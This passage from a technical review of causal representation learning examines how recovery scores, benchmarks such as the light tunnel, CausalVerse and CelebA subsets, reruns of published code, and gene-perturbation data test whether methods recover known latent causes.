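Accuracy on a later task shows that the representation contains the information the task needs, but not how that information is arranged. High accuracy also does not guarantee a correct causal estimate. Suppose ants groom in 10% of video frames whether or not they are exposed to a chemical, and a classifier labels every frame of unexposed ants correctly but mislabels 10% of the frames in which exposed ants are not grooming. If the two groups have the same number of frames, the classifier is right in 95.5% of them. Yet it finds grooming in 19% of frames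 with exposed ants and 10% of frames with unexposed ants, which wrongly suggests that the chemical increases grooming.

Yao and colleagues studied this problem in the ant videos described earlier. They trained 2,400 classifiers and tested whether each one's predictions were independent of the treatment, given the true behaviour. Among classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those that passed this test had a smaller average error in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047). The classifiers all used the same videos, so they are not independent observations and the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

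Even a correct causal graph does not show that the variables are right. In 100 simulated systems with three variables, Yao and colleagues mixed the second variable into the first and then ran LiNGAM on the result. It returned exactly the right graph in 77% of cases.

High disentanglement scores also don't prove that each feature controls a separate concept. Mueller and colleagues studied two language models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe a model's internal activity with a few active features at a time. Most features predicted only one concept, such as tense or sentiment, but changing a feature often affected several concepts.

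### What to report

Joshi and colleagues end with a checklist. The results above help extend it into a procedure for testing methods on known variables.

1. **Match the score to the theorem.** Use the MCC for component-wise recovery, with Spearman correlation if the variables are known only up to invertible functions. Use linear R² for affine recovery and nonlinear R² for blocks. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) does this within a single model, with the MCC for the variables its theorem separates and R² for those it recovers as a block.
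2. **Describe the true variables.** Give their correlations and any exact relations among them. If they are correlated, also compute the score for a deliberate mixture of the true variables. If the mixture scores 0.97, a trained encoder's 0.97 is not evidence of component-wise recovery.
3. **Add a noise baseline.** Score random encoders with the same numbers of coordinates and samples.
4. **Report several scores.** An R² near 1 with a low MCC suggests that the information is present but mixed, a distinction that matters for results on *CausalVerse*. Give R² for each variable separately, because an average can hide one that is missing. R² and DCI-D need at least about 500 samples to be stable in the harder cases.
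5. **Test for leakage.** If the variables are correlated, use conditional independence tests to check whether a coordinate depends on variables it should exclude, and repeat the analysis with a second type of test.

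## Do the methods recover known causes in real and realistic test systems?

Because recovery scores require known latent variables, most researchers test their methods on synthetic data that fit the methods' assumptions. Two benchmarks from 2025 avoid this. One is a physical device whose inputs researchers control, and the other is a large collection of realistic simulated images and videos. None of the three methods tested on the device recovered its five inputs. In the simulated images, several methods kept most of the information about the variables, but their mean correlation coefficients (MCCs) were low.

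### A light tunnel with five known inputs

For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge chose a system so simple that they expected any general-purpose method to work on it. Their system, a *light tunnel*, is a long chamber with a light source at one end. The light passes through two rotating polarizers before it reaches a camera. A computer sets five inputs: the levels of the red, green and blue LEDs (R, G and B, from 0 to 255) and the angles of the polarizers (θ₁ and θ₂). The tunnel also measures the light at three positions, the current that the light source draws, and the angle of each polarizer. The five inputs are the latent variables that a method has to recover from the images and measurements.

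After the first polarizer, the light vibrates in a single direction. The second polarizer lets through a share cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) of it, a relation called Malus's law. That is all of the light if the polarizers are aligned, half of it at 45 degrees and none at 90 degrees. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) gives several models of the camera image. In the simplest, the image is a hexagon with the colour

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) · (R, G, B) / 255.

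In such an idealised tunnel, different inputs could give the same image. Levels of (200, 100, 50) with the polarizers at 45 degrees to each other would give the same image as (100, 50, 25) with the polarizers aligned, and turning both polarizers by the same angle would not change the image. Images from the real tunnel contain more information about the inputs, because its polarizers dim some colours more than others and their frames reflect light. Gamella and colleagues state that different inputs always give different images there.

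To check that the inputs can be predicted from the images, they trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs. On 500 new images, it predicted the inputs with an R² of 0.976 in one dataset and 0.914 in another. If these scores are plain averages over the five inputs, the two angles must average at least 0.78 even in the harder dataset, because the three colour levels cannot score above 1. The images therefore contain the information, but this test does not show whether a method can find it without labels.

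For comparison, Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator. It computes sensor readings from physical formulas and generates images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 separate images from the tunnel.

The experiment tests only assumptions about the mixing function. The red LED has no physical effect on the green one. The green level depends on the red level only if a computer program sets the inputs that way, and the researchers wrote the program to suit each method. The tunnel data therefore cannot show whether causes in nature follow, for example, linear equations with normal noise.

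### Results for three methods

Buchholz and colleagues' contrastive method compares a baseline dataset with one dataset per intervention. For this test, the program drew the inputs from a linear causal model with normal noise and shifted the mean of a different input in each of five other datasets. Each dataset had 10,000 images, for a total of 60,000. The shifts were large, at 7 to 20 times the standard deviation of the input's own noise.

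Over five runs, the method averaged an MCC of 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones. A random encoder with five coordinates would score about 0.02 on the 6,000 test images, so the method learned something from the real images but did not recover the inputs.

Gamella and colleagues measured errors in the graph by the *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), the number of arrows that appear in only one of the two graphs being compared. A reversed arrow therefore adds 2. The SHD was 2 in every run on simulated images, which means one wrong arrow in place of a right one. On real images it averaged 7.6, and the five runs produced very different graphs. The published arrow frequencies add up to five arrows per graph, out of 20 possible. Five arrows placed at random would have an average SHD of 7.5, so by this measure the graphs learned from real images were no better than random guesses.

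The multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues recovers the variables that different views share. Gamella and colleagues divided the tunnel's outputs into four views. The first is the image, which depends on all five inputs. The second combines the current with the readings of two light sensors, and depends only on the colour levels. The third and fourth are the readings of the two angle sensors. Comparing the image with the second view should recover the colour levels as a block, and comparing it with an angle sensor's reading should recover only that polarizer's angle.

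In each comparison, the learned representation predicted the shared inputs better than it predicted the other inputs, but for the angles the difference was barely noticeable. This is surprising because an angle sensor's reading is almost exactly a linear function of the angle, so one of the two encoders receives the angle almost directly. The published score averages over both encoders, and the weak separation probably comes from the image encoder, since the angle sensor's encoder has no other input. The results on simulated data were about as poor.

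CITRIS learns from sequences in which each step records which variable someone intervened on. Its dataset had 100,000 steps. The red level and the first polarizer wandered at random, green moved towards red, and blue moved towards green. The second polarizer turned towards the first if blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. In 70% of the steps, the program also set one input to a random value.

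CITRIS sorts its learned coordinates into one group per input, and each group should predict its own input and no other. On average, a group predicted its own input with an R² of 0.092 on real images and 0.120 on simulated ones. The highest R² between a group and another group's input averaged 0.620 on real images and 0.636 on simulated ones. The inputs in the test images were chosen independently, so correlation among them cannot explain these high values, and information about at least one input must have ended up in the wrong group.

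### Noise, faint traces and fragile code

The contrastive method did much better on the simulator than on the real system, so something the simulator leaves out must have harmed its performance. Gamella and colleagues suspect noise. The light source controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second. This flicker interacts with the camera in a complex way, and the camera also adds noise. The polarizers' angles change the relative strength of these two sources of noise, so the result is not a clean image plus independent noise. Buchholz and colleagues' theory allows at most independent added noise, and their code assumes no noise.

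This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate noise as the cause, because the simulator also smooths out fine detail, such as reflections from the polarizer frames. Averaging many photographs taken with the same inputs could separate the two effects, since it would reduce the noise but keep the detail. The noise does not hide the inputs completely, since the network trained with labels predicted them well from the same photographs.

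Noise cannot be the main reason the other two methods failed, because they also failed on the simulator. In the multi-view test, the image encoder may have missed the angles because they affect the image only weakly. The LED levels affect the image's three colour channels almost directly, whereas the angles mostly change the overall brightness, which the LEDs can change too.

The failure of CITRIS remains unexplained. Gamella and colleagues tried a simpler model of change over time, a smaller latent space, a fixed assignment of coordinates to inputs and twice as much training, but none helped. CITRIS had worked on simulated datasets that look far more complex than the tunnel's images, so the visual simplicity of images is a poor guide to how easily a method can learn from them.

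Small choices also had large effects. The contrastive method failed if the noise terms in the latent model had a nonzero mean, even though the mixing function can in theory absorb such an offset. A method that depends on such details is hard for anyone but its developers to use. A simple programming error is unlikely, because before the main experiment Gamella and colleagues ran each method on synthetic data like those in its original paper, and the methods' developers helped them with the code.

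### Was the test fair?

Gamella and colleagues tested only one method from each family, and they favoured methods with available code. Their results therefore don't show that every method based on interventions, views or time would fail in the tunnel.

They also ran CITRIS without its usual procedure for choosing the best model during training, because that procedure requires an extra dataset with known latent variables, which a user with real data would not have. When they checked against the true inputs during training, they saw no sign that the procedure would have found a much better model.

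The theorem requires perfect interventions, which stop an input from depending on its causes. The paper describes the interventions in the contrastive test only as shifts of an input's mean, so they may have been soft, leaving some of that dependence in place. This could have limited recovery in general, but it cannot explain the drop from 0.891 to 0.285, because the simulated and real images had the same inputs.

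In other respects, the test was easier than normal use because it supplied information that users would usually have to work out themselves. The contrastive method received the correct number of latent variables, and its graphs were cut to the correct number of arrows. The multi-view method received the correct assignment of shared coordinates.

Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure is informative in such a test, because they expect a method that fails on a simple, tightly controlled system to fail on more complex ones, whereas success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere. Failure means that users cannot rely on a method merely because their data seem simple and roughly fit the theorem. It does not prove the method useless, since a method that misses the faint trace of a polarizer may still find an object that moves across the picture. Nor does it refute a theorem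 whose assumptions the tunnel's noise violates. Success would show that a method can cope with this device's optics and noise, but would provide no evidence about its assumptions on the latent causal model, because the program satisfies them by design.

The methods' developers do not appear to have published a reply, and no later paper seems to report a method that recovers the tunnel's inputs. Two later studies used the tunnel for tasks that don't require a method to discover the latent variables. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how the red level affects one light sensor, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) tests predictions from images and sensor readings when conditions change.

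### Simulated scenes that break the assumptions

*CausalVerse*, which Chen, Deng and colleagues released in October 2025, covers a much wider range of systems. Its 24 simulated scenes have 3 to 129 latent variables and include people in rooms, falling objects, robots and city traffic. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. The number of video frames is unclear because the paper gives both 3 million and more than 300 million, while the website gives only the higher figure.

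Chen and colleagues first tested four methods on three scenes that they had not adapted to the methods' assumptions. The scenes show a cylinder compressing a spring, a ray of light bending as it enters a liquid, and a ball rolling up a slope. The table shows each method's average score across the three scenes and the average scores of a network trained on the true variables.

| Method | MCC | R² | Mismatch between method and test |
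|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 | none |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 | too few camera views |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 | designed to recover blocks only |
| Multi-view | 0.40 | 0.84 | designed to recover blocks only |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 | causal graphs not chosen to be sparse |

The "sufficient change" method is a VAE that separates what all camera views have in common from what differs between them. If n variables differ between views, it needs at least 2n + 1 views. The scenes have four, which is enough for only one such variable.

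The paper's contrastive method trains a network to recognise two distorted copies of the same image among copies of other images. The paper cites Buchholz and colleagues for this method, but unlike the method from the light tunnel, it uses no interventions. Its scores are therefore little evidence for or against Buchholz and colleagues' theorem.

### How R² can be 0.97 when the MCC is 0.43

Mixing the variables lowers the MCC but may not lower R², because the regression used to compute R² can undo the mixing. For example, an invertible, equal mixture of four independent variables gives an MCC of 0.5 and an R² of 1.

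The contrastive encoder also gives the regression 512 coordinates to combine. They come from a network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues do not report scores for this network without the contrastive training, so it is unclear how much that training contributed to the 0.97.

Exact relations among a scene's latent variables can also lower the MCC. In the spring scene, the cylinder's height and radius determine its mass, and the mass and the spring's stiffness determine how far the spring is compressed. The scene has five latent variables, but only height, radius and stiffness vary freely. The other two scenes contain similar relations. An encoder that returned the free quantities perfectly and filled its remaining coordinates with noise would lose no information. The table compares the MCC that such an encoder would get with the scores of the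 sufficient-change method.

| Scene | Latent variables | Free quantities | MCC of the free quantities plus noise | MCC of sufficient change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder on a spring | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Bending light | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Ball on a slope | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The last two columns are very close, but this may be a coincidence, because an encoder that mixes the variables could get the same scores. Correlations between individual coordinates and variables would show whether it is, but the paper gives only averages. A low MCC in these scenes therefore does not prove that a method failed to separate the quantities that vary.

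A higher MCC doesn't prove better separation either. In the slope scene, two friction coefficients are proportional to the ball's roughness. If the encoder in the table returned the roughness in three coordinates instead of one, its MCC would rise from 0.43 to 0.71 without any new information.

### Meeting one assumption, and moving to video

Chen and colleagues made a new version of the spring scene with enough camera views for the sufficient-change method, and the method's MCC clearly improved. The new version has 40,040 images, about as many as the original, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

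This experiment met one requirement of one method in one scene, but the exact relations among the variables remained. The cylinder's height and radius are also the same from every camera, so differences between views cannot separate them. More views may have helped the method remove the effects of camera position, which would raise the MCC without separating the physical variables.

A scene that met all of a method's assumptions would be more informative, because failure there would suggest a problem with the training or the amount of data. *CausalVerse* lets users build such scenes by changing the simulation. But its images lack sensor noise, so even a perfect score would not show that a method works with the kind of noise in the light tunnel.

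Results on video were worse. Chen and colleagues tested five methods on a falling object and on a robot working in a study.

| Method | MCC, falling object | R², falling object | MCC, robot | R², robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDOL | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| CaRiNG | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| TDRL | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| iVAE | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Time-contrastive learning | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

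IDOL, which assumes sparse influences, had the best MCCs. CaRiNG, which uses earlier frames to make up for information missing from the current one, also did relatively well on the falling object. But the differences were small, and all the scores were low.

It is hard to tell why the scores were low. This test did not include a network trained on the true variables, so it is unclear how much information about them the videos contain. The methods also received compressed versions of the frames, which may have lost detail. Chen and colleagues suggest that the falling objects were too small for the methods to track their motion easily. In the robot scene, 57 latent variables change over time, but the paper lists only eight latent dimensions for TDRL and CaRiNG. If that means eight coordinates in total, these methods could not have represented all the variables separately.

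### Changing what the network is trained to do

Most of these methods combine a causal constraint, such as sparsity, with a training task, such as reconstructing the input. Identifiability research concentrates on the constraint. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (May 2026), Li and colleagues tested how much the task matters. They varied only the task, keeping TDRL's constraint for the robot videos and the sufficient-change method's constraint for the images of the ball on the slope.

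| Training task | MCC, robot video | R², robot video | MCC, ball images | R², ball images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted one | – | – | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Predict one view from another | – | – | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Predict the next frame | 0.24 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Assign examples to clusters | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
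| Fill in hidden parts of the input | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Reconstruct the network's own intermediate features | 0.08 | 0.69 | – | – |

Contrastive learning had the highest scores in both settings. In the video version, the network uses earlier frames to pick the next frame's features from a set of candidates. In the image version, it matches two views of the same scene. Predicting one view from another also uses pairs but did worse than plain reconstruction, so access to paired views does not by itself explain the improvement.

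The increase in MCC from 0.48 to 0.62 may not mean that the variables are better separated, because the ball scene contains the exact relations described above. Li and colleagues report a single score for each combination, without the spread between training runs, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance, especially since the random seed had a large effect in Locatello and colleagues' experiment. The gap between 0.36 and 0.08 on the robot videos is harder to attribute to chance.

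The best task also depends on the constraint. Filling in hidden parts of the image lowered the MCC from 0.48 to 0.38 under the sufficient-change constraint, but raised it slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43, under a constraint that favours sparse mixing. Li and colleagues have no theory that predicts which combinations of task and constraint will work, and a user who doesn't know the true latent variables could not compare MCCs to find out.

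Even the same method can score differently in different studies. With its usual reconstruction task, TDRL had an MCC of about 0.25 on the robot scene in both Chen and colleagues' experiment and Li and colleagues', but its R² was 0.64 in the first and 0.82 in the second.

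## How well do the datasets used in papers match what the methods assume?

Most tests of causal representation learning use data that a method's developers generated to satisfy their theorem's assumptions. The light tunnel and *CausalVerse* are exceptions. Some papers also use photographs of faces as a real-world test, but the causal graph behind the faces is itself an assumption.

### Data made to fit the theorem

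Suppose researchers prove that a method works if the latent variables have linear causal relations and normal noise. They then generate variables from such a model, mix them with a random network, and train the method on the result. A low MCC points to an error in the proof or the code, poor training, or too little data. A high MCC shows that the method can find the solution the theorem guarantees, at least for systems of that size. As with the light tunnel's programmed inputs, it provides no evidence that real systems have linear causal relations.

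In *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend synthetic data as the only setting where researchers can fully control and know the truth. But they complain that researchers rarely break the assumptions on purpose to see when a method fails. Simulations also contain only the features that someone knew how to model. Their designers usually hope that their own method will perform best, which Gamella and colleagues call a conflict of interest.

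Simulated data can also contain accidental shortcuts to the correct answer. Suppose that in a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, Z₁ has variance 1 and each later variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning. Sorting by variance is unreliable with real measurements because variance depends on the units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit for temperature.

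Fitting a simulator to real data does not remove the problem. Poinsot and colleagues tested RealCause, which learns a generator from real data so that researchers can compare estimated treatment effects with known ones. Its developers had reported an error of 0.17 for a true average effect of 4.02. Over 20 random seeds on the same data, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. The ranking of the estimation methods also changed with the seed.

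### Which datasets researchers reuse

The best figures on dataset reuse come from the neighbouring field of causal discovery. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers that appeared at major machine-learning conferences or online between 2019 and 2024. These papers look for causal relations among variables that are already observed, so the figures do not describe causal representation learning.

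Of the 167 papers, 20% used only purely synthetic data and 62% used some real data. Among those with real data, 35% relied on a single real dataset, *Sachs*, which contains measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in immune cells. *Sachs* is popular partly because it comes with a consensus graph drawn from the biological literature. But studies use different versions of the graph, and many leave out its feedback loops, which most methods cannot represent.

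*Sachs* also includes interventions, so researchers could test whether a learned model predicts the interventions' effects. But when papers in the review used real data with interventions, 89% of the time they reported no score for this kind of prediction.

Brouillard and colleagues write that researchers in causal representation learning compare new methods "almost exclusively on simple synthetic datasets", but they don't count which datasets papers use. They list five common datasets, all made of images. The four for which they give a number of latent variables have between four and seven. Joshi and colleagues counted which scores papers use, but not which datasets, and no comparable count of datasets appears to exist.

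### Two assumed graphs for one set of faces

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" or "young". *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) selects two sets of four labels and assumes a causal graph for each set.

| Subset | Assumed arrows |
|---|---|
| CelebA(BEARD) | age → bald, age → beard, gender → bald, gender → beard |
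| CelebA(SMILE) | smile → mouth open, smile → eyes open, mouth open → eyes open, gender → eyes open |

Both graphs were still in use in 2026, for example in *FlexCausal*. The experiment in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) flips one label of a face, such as gender, and uses the BEARD graph to work out which other labels should change. Nobody can check whether those changes are right, because no photograph shows the same person with the other gender.

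Even if the arrows in the causal graph were right, CelebA would not meet the assumptions of the usual identifiability theorems. The graph's four binary variables have only 16 combinations, so they cannot determine 200,000 different photographs. Most of the theorems also assume continuous variables, and many need data from interventions, which CelebA does not have.

Yang and colleagues' model, CausalVAE, avoids some of these difficulties by using the four labels in training, so it does not have to discover the variables. They scored it with the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which measures how strongly learned coordinates depend on the labels. On BEARD, CausalVAE scored 92.3%. A conditional VAE, which also received the labels but had no causal graph, scored 89.8%, and the standard errors were about 6 points. Methods without labels scored at most 23.5%. The labels could therefore account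 for nearly all of CausalVAE's advantage over those methods.

### Is the graph wrong, or the sample?

A causal graph implies that some variables are independent, and this can be tested. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested it for the BEARD and SMILE subsets in *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning*. The BEARD graph implies that age and gender are independent, but a chi-squared test rejected this with p = 10⁻⁵. The SMILE graph implies that gender is independent of smiling and of having an open mouth, and the tests rejected both.

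Even a weak dependence can give a small p-value. With all 202,599 photographs, a correlation of only about 0.01 gives p = 10⁻⁵. But *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.33 between "male" and "young" in CelebA-HQ, a version of the dataset, and a correlation that strong would give p = 10⁻⁵ with only about 180 photographs. So either Zhu and colleagues used a small sample or the dependence differs greatly between the two versions. If the correlation in the version they used is close to −0.33, it is too strong to ignore.

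Zhu and colleagues then resampled BEARD to fit the graph. They picked a photograph at random and added another with the same age label and the opposite gender. Suppose 90% of the women, 65% of the men and 80% of people overall are labelled young. Each pair contains one man and one woman with the same age label, so 80% of each gender is young in the new sample, which makes age and gender independent. Zhu and colleagues did not resample SMILE, and they advised against using it at all because they found it ethically troubling to assume that gender affects whether someone's eyes are open.

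Whether the resampling is justified depends on where the dependence comes from. In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) suggest a hidden common cause, in which case all the arrows in the graph could still be right. Abd Almageed also co-wrote the 2023 paper. It is hard to think of anything that affects both age and gender, but selection is a plausible alternative. If women tend to be famous at a younger age than men, the women in a collection of celebrities will tend to be younger than the men, even if age and gender are independent in the population.

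If fame depends only on age and gender, selecting famous people does not change how common baldness is among, say, older men. Resampling to balance age and gender then does no harm and makes the data fit a correct graph. But if bald actors get fewer roles, selection also distorts the relation between age and baldness, and resampling does not correct that distortion.

The labels may also be the problem. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) includes "young" among the labels that depend on perceived gender. If annotators judge a 45-year-old man and a 45-year-old woman differently, gender affects the age label but not the person's age. The graph then lacks an arrow from gender to the label, and resampling balances the labels without making "young" mean the same thing for men and women. Comparing the labels with the celebrities' actual ages would help distinguish this explanation from selection.

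The simplest explanation for the dependence between gender and smiling is a missing arrow from gender to smile. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) traces correlations among CelebA's labels to social norms about gender, and such norms could easily affect who smiles for a camera. The arrow would also make gender and an open mouth dependent. However, Zhu and colleagues found that they remained dependent after conditioning on the smile label (p = 7 × 10⁻⁶). The label may be too coarse to remove the dependence, since a faint smile and a broad grin both count as smiling.

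Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also reject the arrow from age to baldness because some young people are bald and some old people are not. This argument is mistaken, because a variable in a structural causal model depends on its own noise as well as its causes, so age can make baldness more likely without determining it. They reject the arrow from gender to open eyes because they see no biological or behavioural reason for it, which is a better argument.

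### What Pendulum, Flow and Shadow leave out

In simulated images, at least the graph is known. Yang and colleagues also created *Pendulum* and *Flow*. In *Pendulum*, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. In *Flow*, a ball raises the water level in a container, and the water level and a hole determine the outflow. Zhu and colleagues added two *Shadow* datasets, which show objects lit by the sun or by a lamp.

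Sadeghi and Abd Almageed checked which of three basic patterns each dataset contains: a chain (A → B → C), a fork (A ← B → C) and a collider (A → B ← C).

| Dataset | Variables | Chain | Fork | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Flow | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Shadow, sunlight | 7 | no | no | yes |
| Shadow, lamp | 8 | no | yes | yes |

They also found no confounders in any of the four, meaning variables that affect both a cause and its effect.

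A dataset that lacks a pattern can still be valid, but it can hide a method's weaknesses. For example, some methods recover only ancestor relations from soft interventions. In a graph without chains, every ancestor is a direct cause, so these methods can still get a perfect score. The SMILE graph has a chain from smile through mouth open to eyes open, but it also has a direct arrow from smile to eyes open, so it cannot reveal this limitation either. Flow is the only one of the six datasets that can reveal it.

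The Shadow datasets have more variables, but their design is still very regular. Each combines seven shapes, seven colours, seven sizes, 20 light directions or positions and six light colours. That gives 41,160 combinations, which is exactly the number of images. Each combination therefore seems to occur once, which makes the five chosen quantities perfectly independent. The renderer computes the remaining variables, such as the shape of the shadow, from the chosen ones, so they have no noise of their own, although the standard model assumes that every variable does.

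### Three models and eight scores

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed trained three models on Pendulum to show how hard such models are to compare. β-VAE, which uses no labels, is a VAE with a stronger penalty to encourage disentanglement. IRS, JEMMIG, MIC and TIC measure how well the learned coordinates match the true variables, while FID, IS and KID measure the quality of the generated images.

| Score | β-VAE | Conditional VAE | CausalVAE |
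|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.865 |
| IRS | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| JEMMIG | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| MIC | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| TIC | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| FID (lower is better) | 15.3 | 14.6 | 169.1 |
| IS | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.05 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.200 |

CausalVAE is the best model on four of these eight scores and the worst on the other four. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed therefore propose combining the scores into the area of an "origami plot", a type of radar chart whose area does not depend on the order of the axes. The area is 0.590 for β-VAE, 0.586 for the conditional VAE and 0.534 for CausalVAE.

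Their formula makes the normalised area the average of the eight scores, after FID, IS and KID are rescaled to run from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best. The ranking therefore depends on which scores are included and which models are compared. Without the three image scores, CausalVAE comes first with 0.65, ahead of β-VAE with 0.55. Adding a very poor fourth model, with an FID of 400, a KID of 0.5 and an IS within the existing range, would raise CausalVAE from last place to first. None of the eight scores measures whether a model found the right graph, so β-VAE can rank first although it does not learn a graph.

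### Rerunning the published code

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also ran the public code for CausalVAE ten times on each of the two synthetic datasets.

| Dataset | Published MIC | Average of ten runs | Average of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
| Flow | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |

The best five reruns reproduce the published result on Flow but fall short of it on Pendulum. The reruns used the best one-to-one matching between coordinates and variables, which can only raise a score, so it does not explain the shortfall. The public code does not cover CelebA, so the reruns do not include it.

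However, the way coordinates were matched to variables may have affected the comparison with other methods. The order of β-VAE's coordinates is arbitrary because it is trained without labels. When Sadeghi and Abd Almageed trained it on Flow, its MIC ranged from 13% to 67%, depending on which coordinate they assigned to which variable. Yang and colleagues had reported 23.6% for β-VAE and 72.1% for CausalVAE. If they matched coordinates to variables in a fixed order, much of that gap could be due to the arbitrary order of β-VAE's coordinates.

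Results on CelebA are hard to compare because studies have trained on different numbers of its photographs. Of four studies that used its causal subsets, two trained on 20,000 photographs, one on 30,000 and one on more than 200,000. The two that trained on 20,000 may not have used the same photographs.

### How often do real data meet the assumptions?

No survey appears to report how often real datasets satisfy the assumptions, for either latent or observed variables. The closest evidence is *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of one dataset with observed variables. The study followed 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters and recorded 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from financial statements. Annotators judged which actions directly affect which items.

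Even after the researchers trimmed extreme values, the top 1% of rows accounted for 27% to 76% of the sum of squares, depending on the item, so a few hundred rows can dominate a fitted model. Forty of the 71 actions were too rare for a reliable test to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The median action occurred alongside another action in the same company and quarter 89% of the time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

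Jonnalagedda and colleagues then tested whether discovery methods could rank an action's direct effects above its other pairings. The methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even with settings tuned on the annotators' answers. A simple correlation between each action and later financial changes scored 0.82. Some of the annotators' judgements may be wrong, and all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 pairs labelled as direct effects.

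## What happens on gene-perturbation, climate, behavioural and language-model data?

In the company data described above, most corporate actions coincided with others, so their effects were hard to separate. Biologists can avoid this problem because they choose which gene to perturb. In a Perturb-seq experiment, each cell receives a CRISPR guide, a piece of RNA that directs the CRISPR machinery to one gene. Researchers then identify each cell's guide and count the cell's RNA molecules. The resulting data cover tens of thousands of cells under hundreds of labelled conditions, which are much like the environments and interventions in the theorems. But the true latent variables are unknown, so researchers can't compute the usual recovery scores and have to judge their models in other ways.

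### How cells differ from the systems in the theorems

The studies below mostly use data from two experiments on K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. In 2019, Norman and colleagues used CRISPR activation to raise the expression of one or two of 112 genes at a time. In 2022, Replogle and colleagues used CRISPR interference to lower the expression of about 10,000 genes in about two million cells.

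The theorems are about interventions on latent variables, but these experiments perturb genes. Researchers usually interpret a latent variable as a *programme*, a group of genes that work together, and assume that perturbing one gene intervenes on one programme or a few. Zhang and colleagues assume exactly one. They started with 105 latent variables, one per targeted gene, and lowered the number until every latent variable was the learned target of at least one perturbation, which left seven. Lopez and colleagues allow several targets and used 50 latent variables for the same experiment. In their fitted model, each perturbation shifted several latent variables, although the prior favoured shifting few.

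CRISPR activation leaves a gene's normal regulators in place, so it is a soft intervention. Even a guide that completely cut a programme off from its causes could look soft in the data, because guides do not always work. Suppose one works in 80% of the cells that receive it. All these cells carry the same label, so the programme's density given its causes is

0.8 · q(z) + 0.2 · p(z | causes),

where q is the density after a successful intervention and p the normal one. The second term still depends on the causes. A guide may also act on genes other than the intended one, and the condition then has several targets.

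Most of the theorems require an intervention on every latent variable, but experimenters who don't know the gene programmes cannot tell whether the genes they perturb cover them all. Lopez and colleagues tested incomplete coverage in simulated cells with 15 latent variables. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.88 when the perturbations covered all 15, 0.85 when they covered 12, 0.71 for seven, 0.59 for four and 0.50 for one.

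The measurements are also much noisier than the theorems allow. Suppose the number of molecules captured for a gene follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 0.5 in one cell state and 1 in another. The count is then zero in 61% of cells in the first state and 37% in the second, so one cell's count is weak evidence of its state. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the mixing adds no noise. Lopez and colleagues model the counts with a negative binomial distribution and treat the total number of molecules captured from a cell as a technical artefact. This is more realistic, but they acknowledge that the identifiability theory behind their method does not cover counts.

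Lopez and colleagues also point out that nobody can verify sufficient variability on real data. Its absence may explain a result from an early version of their project, when they applied two methods with identifiability guarantees, the iVAE and the sparse model of Lachapelle and colleagues, to a large screen of chemicals. Neither did better than an ordinary VAE. They attribute this to the weak effects of most of the chemicals and the large share of variation that came from other sources, such as cell type and the cell cycle.

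### Which cells and perturbations the studies kept

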